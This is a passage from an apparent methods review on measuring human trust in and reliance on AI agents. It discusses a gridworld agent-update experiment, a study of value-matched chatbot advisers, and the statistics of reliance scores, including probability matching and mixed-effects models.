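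The program replaced the agent with another one instead of teaching it from the participant's corrections. It chose the replacement by matching only the positions she had corrected, so an update that followed her wishes could still be worse. For example, if she corrected an agent for picking up red balls, the best match might leave red balls alone but walk through lava on other boards.

### Four ways of showing the change

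The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, which differed in what they saw after each update:

| Group | People analysed | What they saw | Could they keep the old version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 69 | A message that the agent had changed | No |
| Same board | 62 | Both versions playing the board they had just corrected | Yes |
| Random board | 76 | Both versions playing a board drawn at random from a set of 18 | Yes |
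| Contrasting board | 73 | Both versions playing the board where their scores differed most | Yes |

The two versions played side by side on the same board. This avoids a problem with the Pac-Man highlights, which might show the agents in different situations. The researchers also told participants that an update could make the agent worse.

The researchers counted the version with the higher average score over the 18 boards as the better one. They separately recorded which version did better on the board the participant had corrected, and the two results can differ. A contrasting board can also mislead. For example, if the old version scores one point more on 17 boards and nine points less on the contrasting board, it is better on average but loses badly on the contrasting board.

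Finding the contrasting board also required scoring both versions by the participant's own goals. A program that can do that could just show her which version has the higher average. Outside the laboratory, developers often don't know exactly what a user wants. They could still look for moments when two agents would act differently, which doesn't require knowing the user's goals. *I Don't Think So* did this with its Frogger agents.

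### Who noticed the bad updates

The researchers recruited 308 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed data from 280 after excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. The contrasting-board group chose the version with the better 18-board average significantly more often than the same-board group (p = 0.003) and the other two groups (p < 0.0001 for both).

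The notice-only group could not choose, so its "correct choices" are the 65% of updates that helped. That figure is a useful benchmark because anyone who adopts every update can expect to be right about 65% of the time.

The groups differed most when the update was worse. People who saw contrasting boards correctly kept the old version 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board again (p = 0.0002). The test statistic is consistent with 56 correct choices out of 77 in the first group and 29 out of 69 in the second. The p-value is probably too small because the test assumes the choices were independent, and some came from the same person. Still, a gap of 31 percentage points is large. When the update was better, the contrasting-board group had only a small advantage.

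On the board that participants had corrected, the same-board group made the best judgments. There, they chose correctly for 89.8% of the improved updates, compared with 77.7% in the contrasting-board group (p = 0.004). Their overall accuracy on that board was still not significantly higher than if they had adopted every update (p = 0.088).

People also rated the same board higher for helping them see how their feedback had changed the agent, giving it 5.06 out of 7 and the contrasting board 4.55. A researcher who had asked only for this rating would have recommended the higher-rated board, even though it led people to adopt 58% of the worse updates.

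In a May 2026 talk on the work, Solomon described a second experiment, which used the arcade game FruitBot. Contrasting demonstrations again helped people judge updates, mainly the ones that had made the agent worse.

### Letting the agent play for money

After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the final agent would play one more game. Their bonus of up to £1 depended on the score. Basic pay was about £2.90, so the bonus was fairly large for a study of this kind.

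The final agents in the contrasting-board group scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the notice-only group. The largest gap, 1.66 points, is a little less than the value of one green ball. It has two possible causes, because the notice-only group saw no demonstration and could not refuse a bad update. The paper reports no significant difference in final scores between the contrasting-board and same-board groups, despite their very different records with worse updates.

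Most people chose to play the last game themselves. The test statistics and group sizes imply that 34 of 73 people in the contrasting-board group let the agent play (47%), compared with 21 of 62 in the same-board group (34%), 23 of 76 in the random-board group (30%) and 24 of 69 in the notice-only group (35%). The contrasting-board group differed significantly only from the random-board group, and that test was one-sided (p = 0.02).

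It isn't clear how many of these decisions were right, because that depends on how well each participant could play. On average, people in every group rated the agent below themselves. The one sign of warranted trust is that, in the contrasting-board group, people who let the agent play had better agents than people who didn't (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such difference.

The bonus also gave people less reason to judge updates carefully than it may seem. Their choices between versions affected their pay only if they let the agent play at the end, and nearly two-thirds of participants did not.

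### Telling good judgement from a habit

Solomon and colleagues conclude that people who weren't shown contrasting boards often assumed that an update was an improvement. That would explain why the same-board group adopted 58% of worse updates, but people in this group may instead have been following the evidence they had, if they saw the new version win. The program picked each update to match corrections, the latest of which came from the board that this group then saw. In the notice-only group, 74% of updates improved play on the corrected board but only 65% improved the average, so some updates must have helped on that board and hurt elsewhere.

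Adding a group that saw only the notice but could still keep the old version would have measured the habit more directly. Without a demonstration, these people would have had little to base their choice on except their corrections and the fact that the agent had changed.

The experiment can still separate good judgement from a general preference for updates, because some updates were better and others were worse. Suppose Nina and Paul each see 20 updates, of which 13 are improvements:

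| | Nina | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Improved updates adopted | 13 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Worse updates rejected | 7 worse updates, none rejected | 5 of 7 |
| Correct choices | 13 of 20 (65%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Adoption rate, improved against worse | 100% against 100% | 62% against 29% |

Nina takes every update and Paul can partly tell better updates from worse ones, yet both are right 65% of the time. Subtracting the adoption rate for worse updates from the rate for better ones distinguishes the two people. Nina gets 0 points, because she takes updates regardless of quality, and Paul gets 33. The average of the two rates measures each person's general preference for updates. It is 100% for Nina and 45% for Paul, where 50% would mean no preference.

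The same comparison helps explain the gridworld results. On average across the 18 boards, people who saw contrasting boards rejected many more bad updates and adopted slightly more good ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart. If the contrasting boards had only made them suspicious of updates, they would have adopted fewer good ones too.

One remaining weakness is that the researchers did not control who got a worse update, which depended on a participant's corrections and on which agent she had kept. A participant who already had a very good agent would mostly see worse updates, and one who gave careless corrections might also see many. Assigning improvements and deteriorations at random would avoid this problem, but the updates would then no longer follow from people's corrections.

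Research on AI advice uses signal detection theory to draw the same distinction between the ability to tell good advice from bad and a general readiness to accept it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. When the AI disagreed with people's first answer, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Rejecting 80% of the wrong advice is not enough to show good judgement, because they also rejected 66% of the right advice. They leaned towards their own first answers, much as Nina leans towards updates.

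### What the word "updated" adds

Consumer research suggests that a label alone can create a preference. *The Revision Bias* (Garcia-Rada, John and colleagues, 2019) reports eleven studies in which people thought revised things were better even when nothing had objectively improved. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *boost customer interest with product updates* describes a Harvard Business School experiment with a short selfie stick and a long one. Most people chose the long one, but labeling the short one "newer" doubled the number who chose it.

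A label may matter less once people have used the product it describes. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (Von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students used an ordinary computer mouse, sometimes after being told that AI was assisting it. They expected to do better with the supposed AI, but afterwards they did not rate the mouse as easier to use, and their speed and accuracy were no different. In an experiment with two agents, a label should therefore most influence people who have seen little of either agent.

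Telling people that an agent has learned from their feedback has a less predictable effect than telling them it has been updated. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked 107 people to check a face-detection system whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Telling some of them that the system was learning from their feedback had no significant effect on their trust or on how accurate they thought it was. People who had to correct its mistakes by hand thought it had changed more for the worse than people who only had to report them. In two further experiments, on classifying text, people thought the system had improved when it hadn't.

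Correcting an agent might also lead people to prefer its updated version for a reason unrelated to labels. *The Evaluative Advantage of Novel Alternatives* points out that people avoid options that once turned out badly, so they never find out if the bad result was a fluke. New options have no such history. In the gridworld, participants had just gone through the old version's mistakes move by move but had seen at most one game by the new version.

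People may also prefer a newer version because it is better. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants asked for the same chatbot again 5.6 percentage points more often when it was GPT-5.2 than when it was the older GPT-4o. They did not know which chatbot they were using, so version labels cannot explain the difference.

Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, also hides the names until after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed. For the same pair, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when people did pick a winner, they picked the stronger model as often as before. Ratings of an old version collected last year are therefore a poor comparison for ratings of a new one collected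 today. Having the same people compare both versions at the same time is safer.

An experimenter who isn't studying updates can give the agents neutral names, such as Blue and Orange. One who is can make the update the better route planner, Agent A, for half of the drivers and the worse one, Agent B, for the other half, with the other agent as the old version. Suppose drivers use the updated planner for 85% of trips when it is Agent A and 55% when it is Agent B. Agent A then gets 85% of trips in one half and 45% in the other, an average of 65%, which is 15 points above an even split. The updated planner averages 70%, or 20 points above an even split. A researcher who tested only the first half would report that drivers used the better planner for 85% of trips, but 20 of the 35 points above an even split would come from a preference for the update.

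These averages describe the groups, not any one driver. A driver who gave every trip to Agent A after a single update might judge updates well or might accept every one, as Nina does. To find out which, the researcher would have to give the same driver several updates, some better than the old version and some worse.

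## Choosing among AI advisers that share one's decisions or one's reasons

Researchers can tell which of two agents is better when they can measure performance, such as whether a route planner arrives late, whether a robot names a hairbrush correctly or how many points a gridworld agent scores. They have no such measure when someone asks a chatbot whether to skip a friend's birthday party to prepare for work. One chatbot might recommend what she would have done anyway, but for reasons that don't matter to her. Another might start from what she cares about and reach a conclusion she didn't expect.

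Eunkyu Park and colleagues studied this kind of choice in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. Their 121 participants read advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas and said which chatbot they would ask. They then picked advisers for new tasks without seeing what any of them would say, and this time they could turn down all three.

### Three advisers made to measure

Participants first filled in a standard values questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how much each of 21 descriptions of a person was like them. Their answers gave a score for each of ten values, such as benevolence (caring for friends and family) and achievement (personal success). Each dilemma had two options, one for each of two opposed values. The researchers treated the option that matched a participant's higher-scoring value as her decision.

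In one dilemma, a worker must choose between her best friend Maya's 30th birthday party and preparing for a big presentation on Monday. Suppose Leah scores higher on benevolence than on achievement. She would get this advice:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully matching | Go to the party | Maya needs a close friend beside her |
| Decision-only | Go to the party | Keeping demanding commitments builds a reputation for competence |
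| Reasons-only | Stay home and prepare | Caring for Maya means not turning up too exhausted to be good company |

If a participant scored higher on achievement, her fully matching adviser would tell her to stay home for the sake of the presentation. Each adviser followed the same pattern in all eight dilemmas, so participants could learn how it worked.

The advisers were called AdvisorBot Blue, Green and Pink. The researchers counterbalanced which colour went with which type of adviser. Each type kept its colour for any one participant, but the order of the replies on the screen changed at random.

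The researchers also had replies from a fourth adviser that matched neither the person's decision nor her reasons, but they did not show these replies. The study can therefore test whether sharing a person's reasons helps an adviser that recommends her option, but not whether it helps one that recommends the other option.

The dilemmas were also fairly unusual. GPT-5.5, which helped select them, found a clash between opposed values in only 57 of the initial set of 200 everyday dilemmas. More often, the two sides rested on neighbouring values, such as caring for one person and keeping a family secure.

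### Choices with the replies on screen

After reading the three replies to a dilemma, participants said which adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. The wording resembles the "ask" question in the children's studies, but because the answers were already on the screen, it worked more like the "endorse" question.

Participants chose the adviser that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decisions 31%, and the one that matched only their decisions 29%. The reasons-only adviser's lead over each of the others was statistically significant but not large. On average, each person chose it about 3.2 times out of eight, compared with 2.7 for an even split.

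So people seemed to prefer an adviser that shared their values but recommended the option they would not have picked. The researchers suggest that people who seek advice may want to consider an alternative argued from things they already care about. That may be right, but the researchers inferred what participants would do from the questionnaire instead of asking them. Because 88% of participants put concern for others above personal success and power, the reasons-only adviser usually gave unselfish reasons for the self-interested option in the four dilemmas about that conflict. It told people to take the better-paid job at an unethical company and improve the company from inside, or to charge a friend for playing at her fundraiser before resentment spoiled the friendship.

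A person can care about her friends more than her career and still want to be paid. For many participants, the adviser that supposedly disagreed with them may have recommended what they wanted to do. The preference for the reasons-only adviser was stronger in these four dilemmas than in the other four, which would fit this explanation.

The lopsided sample also makes it hard to separate the effect of the adviser type from the effect of the particular replies. Nearly everyone saw the same text about charging the friend as the reasons-only reply, so if people preferred that text because it was well written, their preference would look like an effect of shared reasons. If half the participants had put achievement first, the same text would have been the decision-only reply for them.

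Participants' explanations give the researchers' account little support. Of the 95 people who explained their choice of the best adviser overall, 18 praised its balance or fairness. Eleven of those 18 had picked the decision-only adviser, and only five had picked the reasons-only adviser. These numbers are small, and praising an adviser's balance is not quite the same as saying it offers a new perspective.

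The fully matching and decision-only advisers, which made the same recommendation, did about equally well. People may not much mind why an adviser agrees with them, or they may not have noticed that the reasons differed. In a pretest, other readers rated how different the reasons behind the same recommendation were at only 3.02 out of 5. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Critical or Compliant?* that users may assume an AI's reasoning is correct whenever its output looks acceptable. Someone who agreed with "go to the party" may therefore not have examined the argument for it.

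The preference for the reasons-only adviser seems to conflict with research on flattery by chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people on disputes with friends, relatives and others. People trusted a chatbot more if it took their side, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. But the other chatbot told people that they were in the wrong. None of Park's advisers criticised anyone, and people probably find a different suggestion easier to welcome than criticism.

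### Choices without seeing the replies

In the second stage, participants considered six tasks, including apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and deciding which job candidates should advance. For each task, they said which adviser, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act for them. They also read messages from five friends who wanted advice, and chose whether to write back themselves or let an adviser draft a reply that they could edit. They never saw what an adviser would have written.

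In the second stage, people did not reliably prefer any one adviser. Those who picked an adviser chose the fully matching one more often than the reasons-only one by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 14.6). In the first stage, they had chosen it less often by 8.3 points. Among the 114 people who could be compared across both stages, the shift towards the fully matching adviser was 12.9 points (p = 0.001).

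The fully matching adviser led the reasons-only adviser by 6.7 points for consulting, 8.9 for drafting and only 1.6 for acting alone. These results don't support the researchers' suggestion that people may pay more attention to an adviser's decisions when it will be making them on their behalf, since the lead should then have been largest for acting alone. None of the leads was statistically significant, so they can't establish the opposite pattern either.

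The shift may simply mean that the first-stage preference did not carry over. In the first stage, the 114 people had favoured the reasons-only adviser over the fully matching one by 6.9 points (12.9 − 6.0). If everyone had then chosen advisers by colour alone, that gap would have closed, producing a shift of 6.9 points. The confidence interval for the actual shift, 5.0 to 20.6 points, includes that value.

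People do not seem to have picked at random on each task, since that would have made the confidence interval for the 6.0-point lead about half as wide. More likely, many people stuck with one adviser but disagreed about which type was best.

The second stage also had new tasks and new roles for the advisers, and participants could open a recap. The instructions described the recap as a reminder of what participants had said about each adviser and what each adviser had decided. If it reminded participants of the decisions more clearly than the reasons, the recap alone could have caused a shift towards matching decisions. It also means that the second stage, unlike the test phase in Miller's design, was not a pure test of memory.

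A better-controlled comparison would use the same new dilemmas throughout. Participants would choose an adviser before seeing the replies and again afterwards, so that the only change was whether they had seen the replies.

### Why the opt-outs count in only one analysis

When the researchers compared the two stages, they left out every choice of "none of them". Suppose Tom picks the fully matching adviser for four of the eight dilemmas and each of the other two advisers for two. Later, he turns down all the advisers for eight of 16 tasks, picks the fully matching adviser for four, and picks each of the others for two. The fully matching adviser's share of all his choices falls from 50% to 25%, although he still picks it twice as often as either of the others. Without the opt-outs, its share is 50% in both stages.

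The researchers had to keep the opt-outs to find out how often people wanted any adviser at all. With the opt-outs included, Tom's rate is eight out of 16, or 50%.

Leaving out refusals makes the percentages comparable, but people who refuse may have different preferences from those who don't. Seven participants turned down every adviser in the second stage and so dropped out of the comparison. The published averages imply that these seven had chosen the reasons-only adviser for roughly 55% of the dilemmas, compared with 40% overall.

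Research on other kinds of choice gives mixed evidence about how much an opt-out matters. Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, had 781 Dutch people with diabetes choose between lifestyle programmes, with and without the option of taking neither. In 13 of the 18 choices, the opt-out took noticeably more people from one programme than from the other, but the overall importance of the programmes' features stayed the same. *Blood Donors' Preferences Toward Incentives for Donation in China* reports no significant difference between choices with and without an opt-out.

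An opt-out may also affect people who don't use it. *Rejectable Choice Sets*, a study of consumers, reports that offering a no-choice option can change which product people pick. If the same is true of advisers, removing the refusals afterwards cannot recreate the choices people would have made without the opt-out.

One remedy is to ask two questions, as Frey, Leigh and colleagues (2025) did in *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments*. They made people choose between two services and then asked whether they would use the chosen one at all. Asking both questions about the advisers would give a preference among the three for every task and a refusal rate. It would also help with people who choose "none" mainly to avoid a difficult comparison, because they would have to compare the advisers first.

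### What a forced choice would have hidden

Participants turned down all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% of those about drafting and 38% of those about acting. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative because both used the same six tasks. Both questions appeared on one screen, which may have encouraged people to answer them differently, but the 26-point gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

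The proportion of tasks for which people would use any adviser fell from 88% for consulting to 62% for letting the adviser act. A forced choice would have hidden this drop, because the researchers would have recorded an adviser for every task in every role. The results might then have suggested that the adviser's role hardly mattered, since each type of adviser got about a third of the choices among people who let one act, and the shares for consulting were similar.

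The refusals were also unevenly spread across participants. Twenty-eight of the 121 would not let any adviser act on any of the six tasks, and they made about three-fifths of all refusals in that role. The other 93 refused only about 19% of the time. In Veldwijk's study, just over a fifth of participants similarly opted out every time. People who always refuse may object to chatbots acting for people at all, whatever they think of these three. A forced choice would have recorded them as relying on one of the three on every task.

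People with clearer priorities among their values opted out of using an adviser more often, even when one matched those priorities. The researchers divided participants into three groups by the gap between their scores on the competing values. The group with the widest gaps refused 41% of drafts, compared with 16% in the group with the narrowest. This result is a little surprising, though the analysis was exploratory.

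Participants may opt out for different reasons. Someone who writes back to a friend herself may distrust the advisers, think that a friend deserves a personal reply, or want help without giving up control. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* and report that people often wanted an AI agent to do much of a task while they stayed involved or had the final say. "Often" may overstate how common the desire for control was, because only 8.8% of the written answers included an explicit request to review, approve or override what the AI did.

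### No adviser was the right one

Trust is warranted only if the agent's trustworthiness causes it. None of these three advisers was more trustworthy than the others, because the researchers chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree. The 40% for the reasons-only adviser therefore measures preference and, unlike the share of trips that a driver gives to the better route planner, doesn't show whether trust is warranted.

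A researcher could create a standard by defining the contract as "do what I would do". Leah would first divide the $1,000 among charities herself, and the best adviser would be the one whose division came closest to hers. But the same adviser could be trustworthy in one role and not in another. This standard might work for choosing an adviser to act in her name, but it would be a poor one for choosing an adviser to consult, since an adviser that always agreed with her would never catch a mistake.

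Even this standard would require the advisers to have answers, but in the second stage they had none. Nobody had defined what a fully matching adviser would do with job applications, so participants had to guess from eight dilemmas about other subjects.

They also had nothing to lose, because the tasks were hypothetical and no adviser sent a message or gave money away. By Miller's standard, their choices do not demonstrate trust. Refusal rates might rise or fall if the tasks were real, because someone could lose a friend over a clumsy apology, but a chatbot that really answered her messages would also save her time.

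## Turning choices into a reliance score

When the experimenter knows which agent is better, unlike in the study of AI advisers, each participant's choices can count as right or wrong, and a simple division turns them into a score:

*reliance score = tasks given to Agent A ÷ all tasks*

A driver who gives Agent A 14 of 20 trips has a reliance score of 0.70 for Agent A. In a forced choice, her score for Agent B is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, so reporting both adds nothing. If participants can turn down both agents, the two scores no longer add up to 1, and the researcher has to report the refusals as well.

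People who guess score 0.5 on average, but their individual scores vary widely when there are few tasks. With three tasks, one guesser in eight gets all three right (½ × ½ × ½), so a group of 40 guessers would include about five with perfect scores. With 20 tasks, about one guesser in a million would get a perfect score, though about 6% would still score 0.70 or higher.

Those figures apply to a guesser who chooses at random on every task. Someone who picks the Blue planner for no reason and sticks with it will score either 1.0 or 0, however many tasks there are. If the researcher has counterbalanced the colours, about as many of these people will end up with the worse planner as with the better one. So if 40% of participants score 1.0 and 10% score 0, perhaps a quarter of the perfect scores are due to luck. This correction is rough, because some people who scored 0 may have studied the evidence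 and misread it.

### Different groups with the same average

An average score of 0.70 can come from very different groups. Everyone might choose Agent A on 70% of tasks. Or 40% of people might always choose it while the other 60% guess, since 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. The spread of individual scores usually tells these groups apart:

| Group | Average score | Standard deviation with 20 tasks |
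|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses Agent A on 70% of tasks | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 40% always choose Agent A, 60% guess | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 70% always choose Agent A, 30% always choose Agent B | 0.70 | 0.46 |

The difference matters to anyone trying to improve an explanation method. In the second group, the explanation worked perfectly for some people and not at all for most, so the researcher should find out what the guessers missed. In the third, 30% of people reached a firm but wrong conclusion, and they may have misread the explanation in the same way. A chart of individual scores would show these patterns only if each person did enough tasks. With three tasks, 34% of the first group and 48% of the second would get all three right, a difference that is hard to detect in a small sample.

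### Why the score is not a degree of trust

A driver who knows that Agent A is on time on 80% of trips and Agent B on 60% should always choose Agent A, so a score of 0.70 should not be read as 70% trust in Agent A. If she chooses Agent A on only 70% of trips, she is on time on 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74% of them instead of 80%. At the rates in the study on paper, where an on-time trip adds 10p and a late one removes 10p, she earns 24p less on average over 20 trips.

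She should still always choose Agent A if Agent B is on time on 79% of trips. The size of the gap affects how much worse the wrong choice is, but not which choice is right, so a fully informed person who wants to be on time scores 1.0 however small the gap is. Someone who thinks Agent A is slightly better will also score 1.0, whether they think both agents are excellent or both are terrible.

Suppose a driver only wants the highest average bonus and thinks there is a 60% chance that Agent A is the better planner. If the gap between the agents would be the same size whichever is better, she does best by choosing Agent A every time, so her doubt doesn't justify a middling score either. A cautious driver might split her trips to avoid giving them all to the worse planner, and her score would then partly reflect her attitude to risk.

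### Probability matching

Many people split their choices even when they have plenty of evidence about which option is better. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s with a simpler task, in which people repeatedly predict which of two things will happen. People tend to predict each outcome about as often as it occurs, which is called probability matching.

In *Probability matching does not decrease under cognitive load*, Schulze, James and colleagues (2019) had 162 students predict 500 times whether a coloured square would appear at the top or the bottom of a screen. It appeared at the top with a probability of 75%, and each correct prediction earned a cent. The researchers told the students that the order was random. Someone who always predicts the top will be right 75% of the time, but someone who predicts it on 75% of trials will be right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

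The students chose the likelier position more often over time, but in the last 100 trials only 57 of them (35%) chose it at least 95% of the time. An earlier experiment had suggested that people choose better when a memory task distracts them. Schulze and colleagues repeated it with over five times as many people and found no such effect.

Here too, the average combines people who use different strategies. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (2022), Saldana, Claidière and colleagues gave 39 people 480 choices between two shapes, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%. In the last 60 choices, 13 people almost always chose the better shape, 11 matched, eight were in between and six chose at random. The last person could have been matching or choosing at random. With three shapes, one of which was still rewarded 70% of the time, 26 of 39 people almost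 always chose the best one. Baboons almost always chose the best shape whether there were two or three.

Saldana and colleagues suggest that people match because they are looking for a pattern in the order of outcomes, and that they give up when a third option makes the search too hard. If so, an experiment with exactly two agents is the most likely to produce matching. Another explanation is that people know roughly how often each outcome should occur and make their predictions fit those frequencies. People do this even without feedback, for example when they have to guess all at once how ten rolls of a die with seven green faces and three red ones will land. This closely resembles assigning 20 trips to two planners without finding out how any of them went.

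A matcher's choices between two route planners are harder to predict, because both planners can be on time on the same trip, whereas exactly one option is right each time in the prediction experiments. A driver who chose the planners in proportion to their success rates would use Agent A for 80 ÷ (80 + 60) = 57% of her trips. She might instead match how often Agent A is the punctual one when only one planner is on time, which is 73% if their delays are independent. So a score of 0.57 or 0.73 could come from someone who knows exactly how good both planners are.

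After the last choice, the researcher can check for this by asking participants how many of 20 new trips each planner would complete on time. A participant who answers 16 and 12 but scored 0.57 has judged the planners well but made poor use of that judgment when choosing. The instructions can also mention that participants may choose the same planner every time. Saldana and colleagues cite work by Derek Koehler and Greta James in which people were more likely to stick with the better option once they were told they could.

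### When each agent is better at something

Splitting tasks between two agents can also be the best policy. Suppose half of the trips are on motorways and half in the city. Agent A is now on time for 90% of motorway trips and 50% of city trips, and Agent B for 60% and 70%. Agent A is better overall, at 70% against 65%, so the usual score counts every choice of Agent A as correct, even for city trips.

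| Driver | Reliance score | Trips on time |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses Agent A on motorways and Agent B in the city | 0.5 | 80% |
| Always chooses Agent A | 1.0 | 70% |
| Guesses | 0.5 | 67.5% |

The driver who understands the planners best gets the same score as one who guesses. A driver who knows only which planner is better overall gets a perfect score, even though she is late more often than necessary.

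Calculating a separate score for each kind of trip solves the problem. The first driver scores 1.0 on motorways and 0 in the city, and the guesser scores 0.5 on both. The researcher could also count a choice as correct when the driver picks the better planner for that kind of trip. Then the first driver scores 1.0 and the other two score 0.5. Either way, the researcher has to measure how well both agents do each kind of task before the experiment starts. Otherwise the researcher could easily mistake a participant's good judgement for inconsistency.

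### Feedback and exploration

Without feedback in the test phase, choosing Agent B teaches participants nothing, so they have no reason to try it unless they think it is better. With feedback, a driver who believes Agent A is probably better might still try Agent B now and then to make sure. Each of those trips would lower her score, even though it could be sensible to check.

People seem to explore more than they need to. Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, fitted a learning model to the choices of 84 young adults in a task where one option paid out 70% of the time. They estimated that 85% of participants looked for patterns, but that this had only a 6% impact on performance, compared with 19% for exploration and 13% for giving too much weight to recent outcomes. Participants could work out after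 every choice what the other option would have paid, so they had nothing to gain from trying it. So showing drivers how both planners did on each trip would probably not stop them from exploring.

An experiment called the multi-arm trust game shows how choices can shift when people get feedback and the agents change. In *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* (2021), each participant received 40 points in each of 120 rounds and could keep them or send any number to three agents. The points an agent accepted were multiplied by four, and the agent then sent some back. One agent was available in every round, another in about one round in three and the third in about one in six. Participants got back any points they sent to an unavailable agent. All three agents were scripted, but the researchers told some participants that they were people and others that they were algorithms, which made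 little difference.

For the first 70 rounds, an available agent returned 75% of the multiplied points, or three points for every point sent. Participants sent more and more to the agent that was always available and less and less to the other two. The researchers interpret this as trust fading when people interact with an agent less often, and participants did rate the always-available agent as more trustworthy at the end. But the allocations can also be explained more simply, because participants could earn the most by favouring that agent even if they considered all three equally generous. A point sent to the always-available agent came back as three points, while a point sent to the others came back as about 1.7 or 1.3 on average, because in most rounds the point came back unchanged.

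After round 70, the agents returned, on average, only as much as they received. Participants sharply cut what they sent to their favourite and briefly sent a little more to the two agents they had trusted least. The researchers see this as an attempt to build trust with other agents after a trusted one has let them down. If that is right, a participant who suddenly starts choosing the worse of two agents may be testing it rather than trusting it.

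This is weak evidence, though. The rise was so small and short that the study's main statistical model did not detect it. The researchers had also excluded 11 of the 44 participants, mostly because their choices looked erratic, which is hard to tell apart from exploration. By then all three agents returned what they received, so participants lost nothing by moving points among them. People might explore less if trying a worse agent lost them money.

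Feedback also makes the score depend on when the researcher stops. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, reanalysed data from 504 people who each drew 100 cards from four decks, two of which paid better overall. People preferred the bad decks for about the first 20 cards and the good decks for the last 40. Over all 100 cards, they chose a good deck 54% of the time. A researcher who stopped after about 60 cards would have found an average close to 50% and might have concluded that nobody had learned. When a test phase has to include feedback, reporting scores for successive blocks of tasks is better than reporting a single average.

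### Comparing groups

A score above 0.5 shows that people could tell the agents apart to some extent. Only a comparison with the baseline group can show that the explanation helped, because people may have learned as much from watching the agents without an explanation.

In *Flexibility in data interpretation*, people answered two-option questions about data presented in different formats. They were right 74%, 69% and 63% of the time on three kinds of question, all significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The overall effect of format just missed significance (p = 0.056), but format did matter for particular kinds of question. Testing only against 50% would have shown that people could read the data, but not whether any format helped.

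Comparing each group with 0.5 separately can also mislead. Say the forecast group scores 0.60 and the baseline group 0.56, each with a standard error of 0.04. The forecast group is significantly above 0.5 (by 2.5 standard errors), while the baseline group is not (1.5). But the groups differ by only 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.057, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Similarly, in the 2021 Pac-Man study, the group with random clips and no heat maps did not clearly beat guessing, but that result alone would not have shown that highlights were better.

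### Twenty choices from one person

If 100 people in each group make 20 choices each, the researcher has 2,000 choices per group. The researcher shouldn't count these as 2,000 independent pieces of evidence, because one person's choices tend to be similar. If someone has chosen Agent A 19 times, her twentieth choice adds little information.

In the group where 40% always choose Agent A and 60% guess, treating the 2,000 choices as independent gives the average a standard error of about 0.010, when the correct figure is 0.026. If both groups vary this much, the same mistake would give a five-point difference between them a p-value below 0.001 instead of about 0.17.

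The easiest solution is to give each person one score and compare the two groups' averages, as the study on paper does. This handles the main problem, but it treats all tasks as interchangeable, and methods designed for unbounded measurements can give odd results near 0% and 100%. *Mirror symmetry and aging*, a study of visual perception, gives the example of an average accuracy of 90% with a confidence interval from 65% to 115%.

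Mixed-effects logistic regression avoids both difficulties by analysing each choice separately while keeping track of who made it and on which task. For a choice where the probability of picking Agent A is *p*, the model is:

*log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = baseline + group effect + person effect + task effect*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. Odds can be any positive number, so the model cannot predict a probability above 100%. If a typical person in the baseline group chooses Agent A 60% of the time, the odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. If the forecast raises this to 70%, the odds become 2.33, and the group effect is an odds ratio of 2.33 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.56.

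The model includes a person effect because some people choose Agent A more often than others do, whatever they have seen, and a task effect because people choose Agent A more often on some tasks than on others. *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, a memory experiment, uses the same kind of model to account for differences in people's memories and in how hard the items are to remember.

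The usual version of the model assumes that person effects follow a bell curve, with most people near the middle. A group in which some people always choose Agent A and the rest guess doesn't fit this assumption. Someone who always chooses Agent A also has infinite observed odds of choosing it, so the model estimates her tendency partly from everyone else's. A researcher should therefore look at the chart of individual scores first and check that the model and the simple comparison of averages lead to the same conclusion.

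### More people or more tasks

Adding participants and adding tasks both make an average score more precise, but not equally. Baker's team gives a formula for the standard error with *N* participants and *k* tasks each:

*standard error = √(b² ÷ N + w² ÷ (N × k))*

Here *b* is the standard deviation between people's true scores, and *w* is the typical standard deviation of one person's choices from task to task. More tasks shrink only the second part, while more people shrink both. In the group in which 40% always choose Agent A and 60% guess, *b* is about 0.24 and *w* about 0.39:

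| Participants | Tasks each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.025 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.018 |

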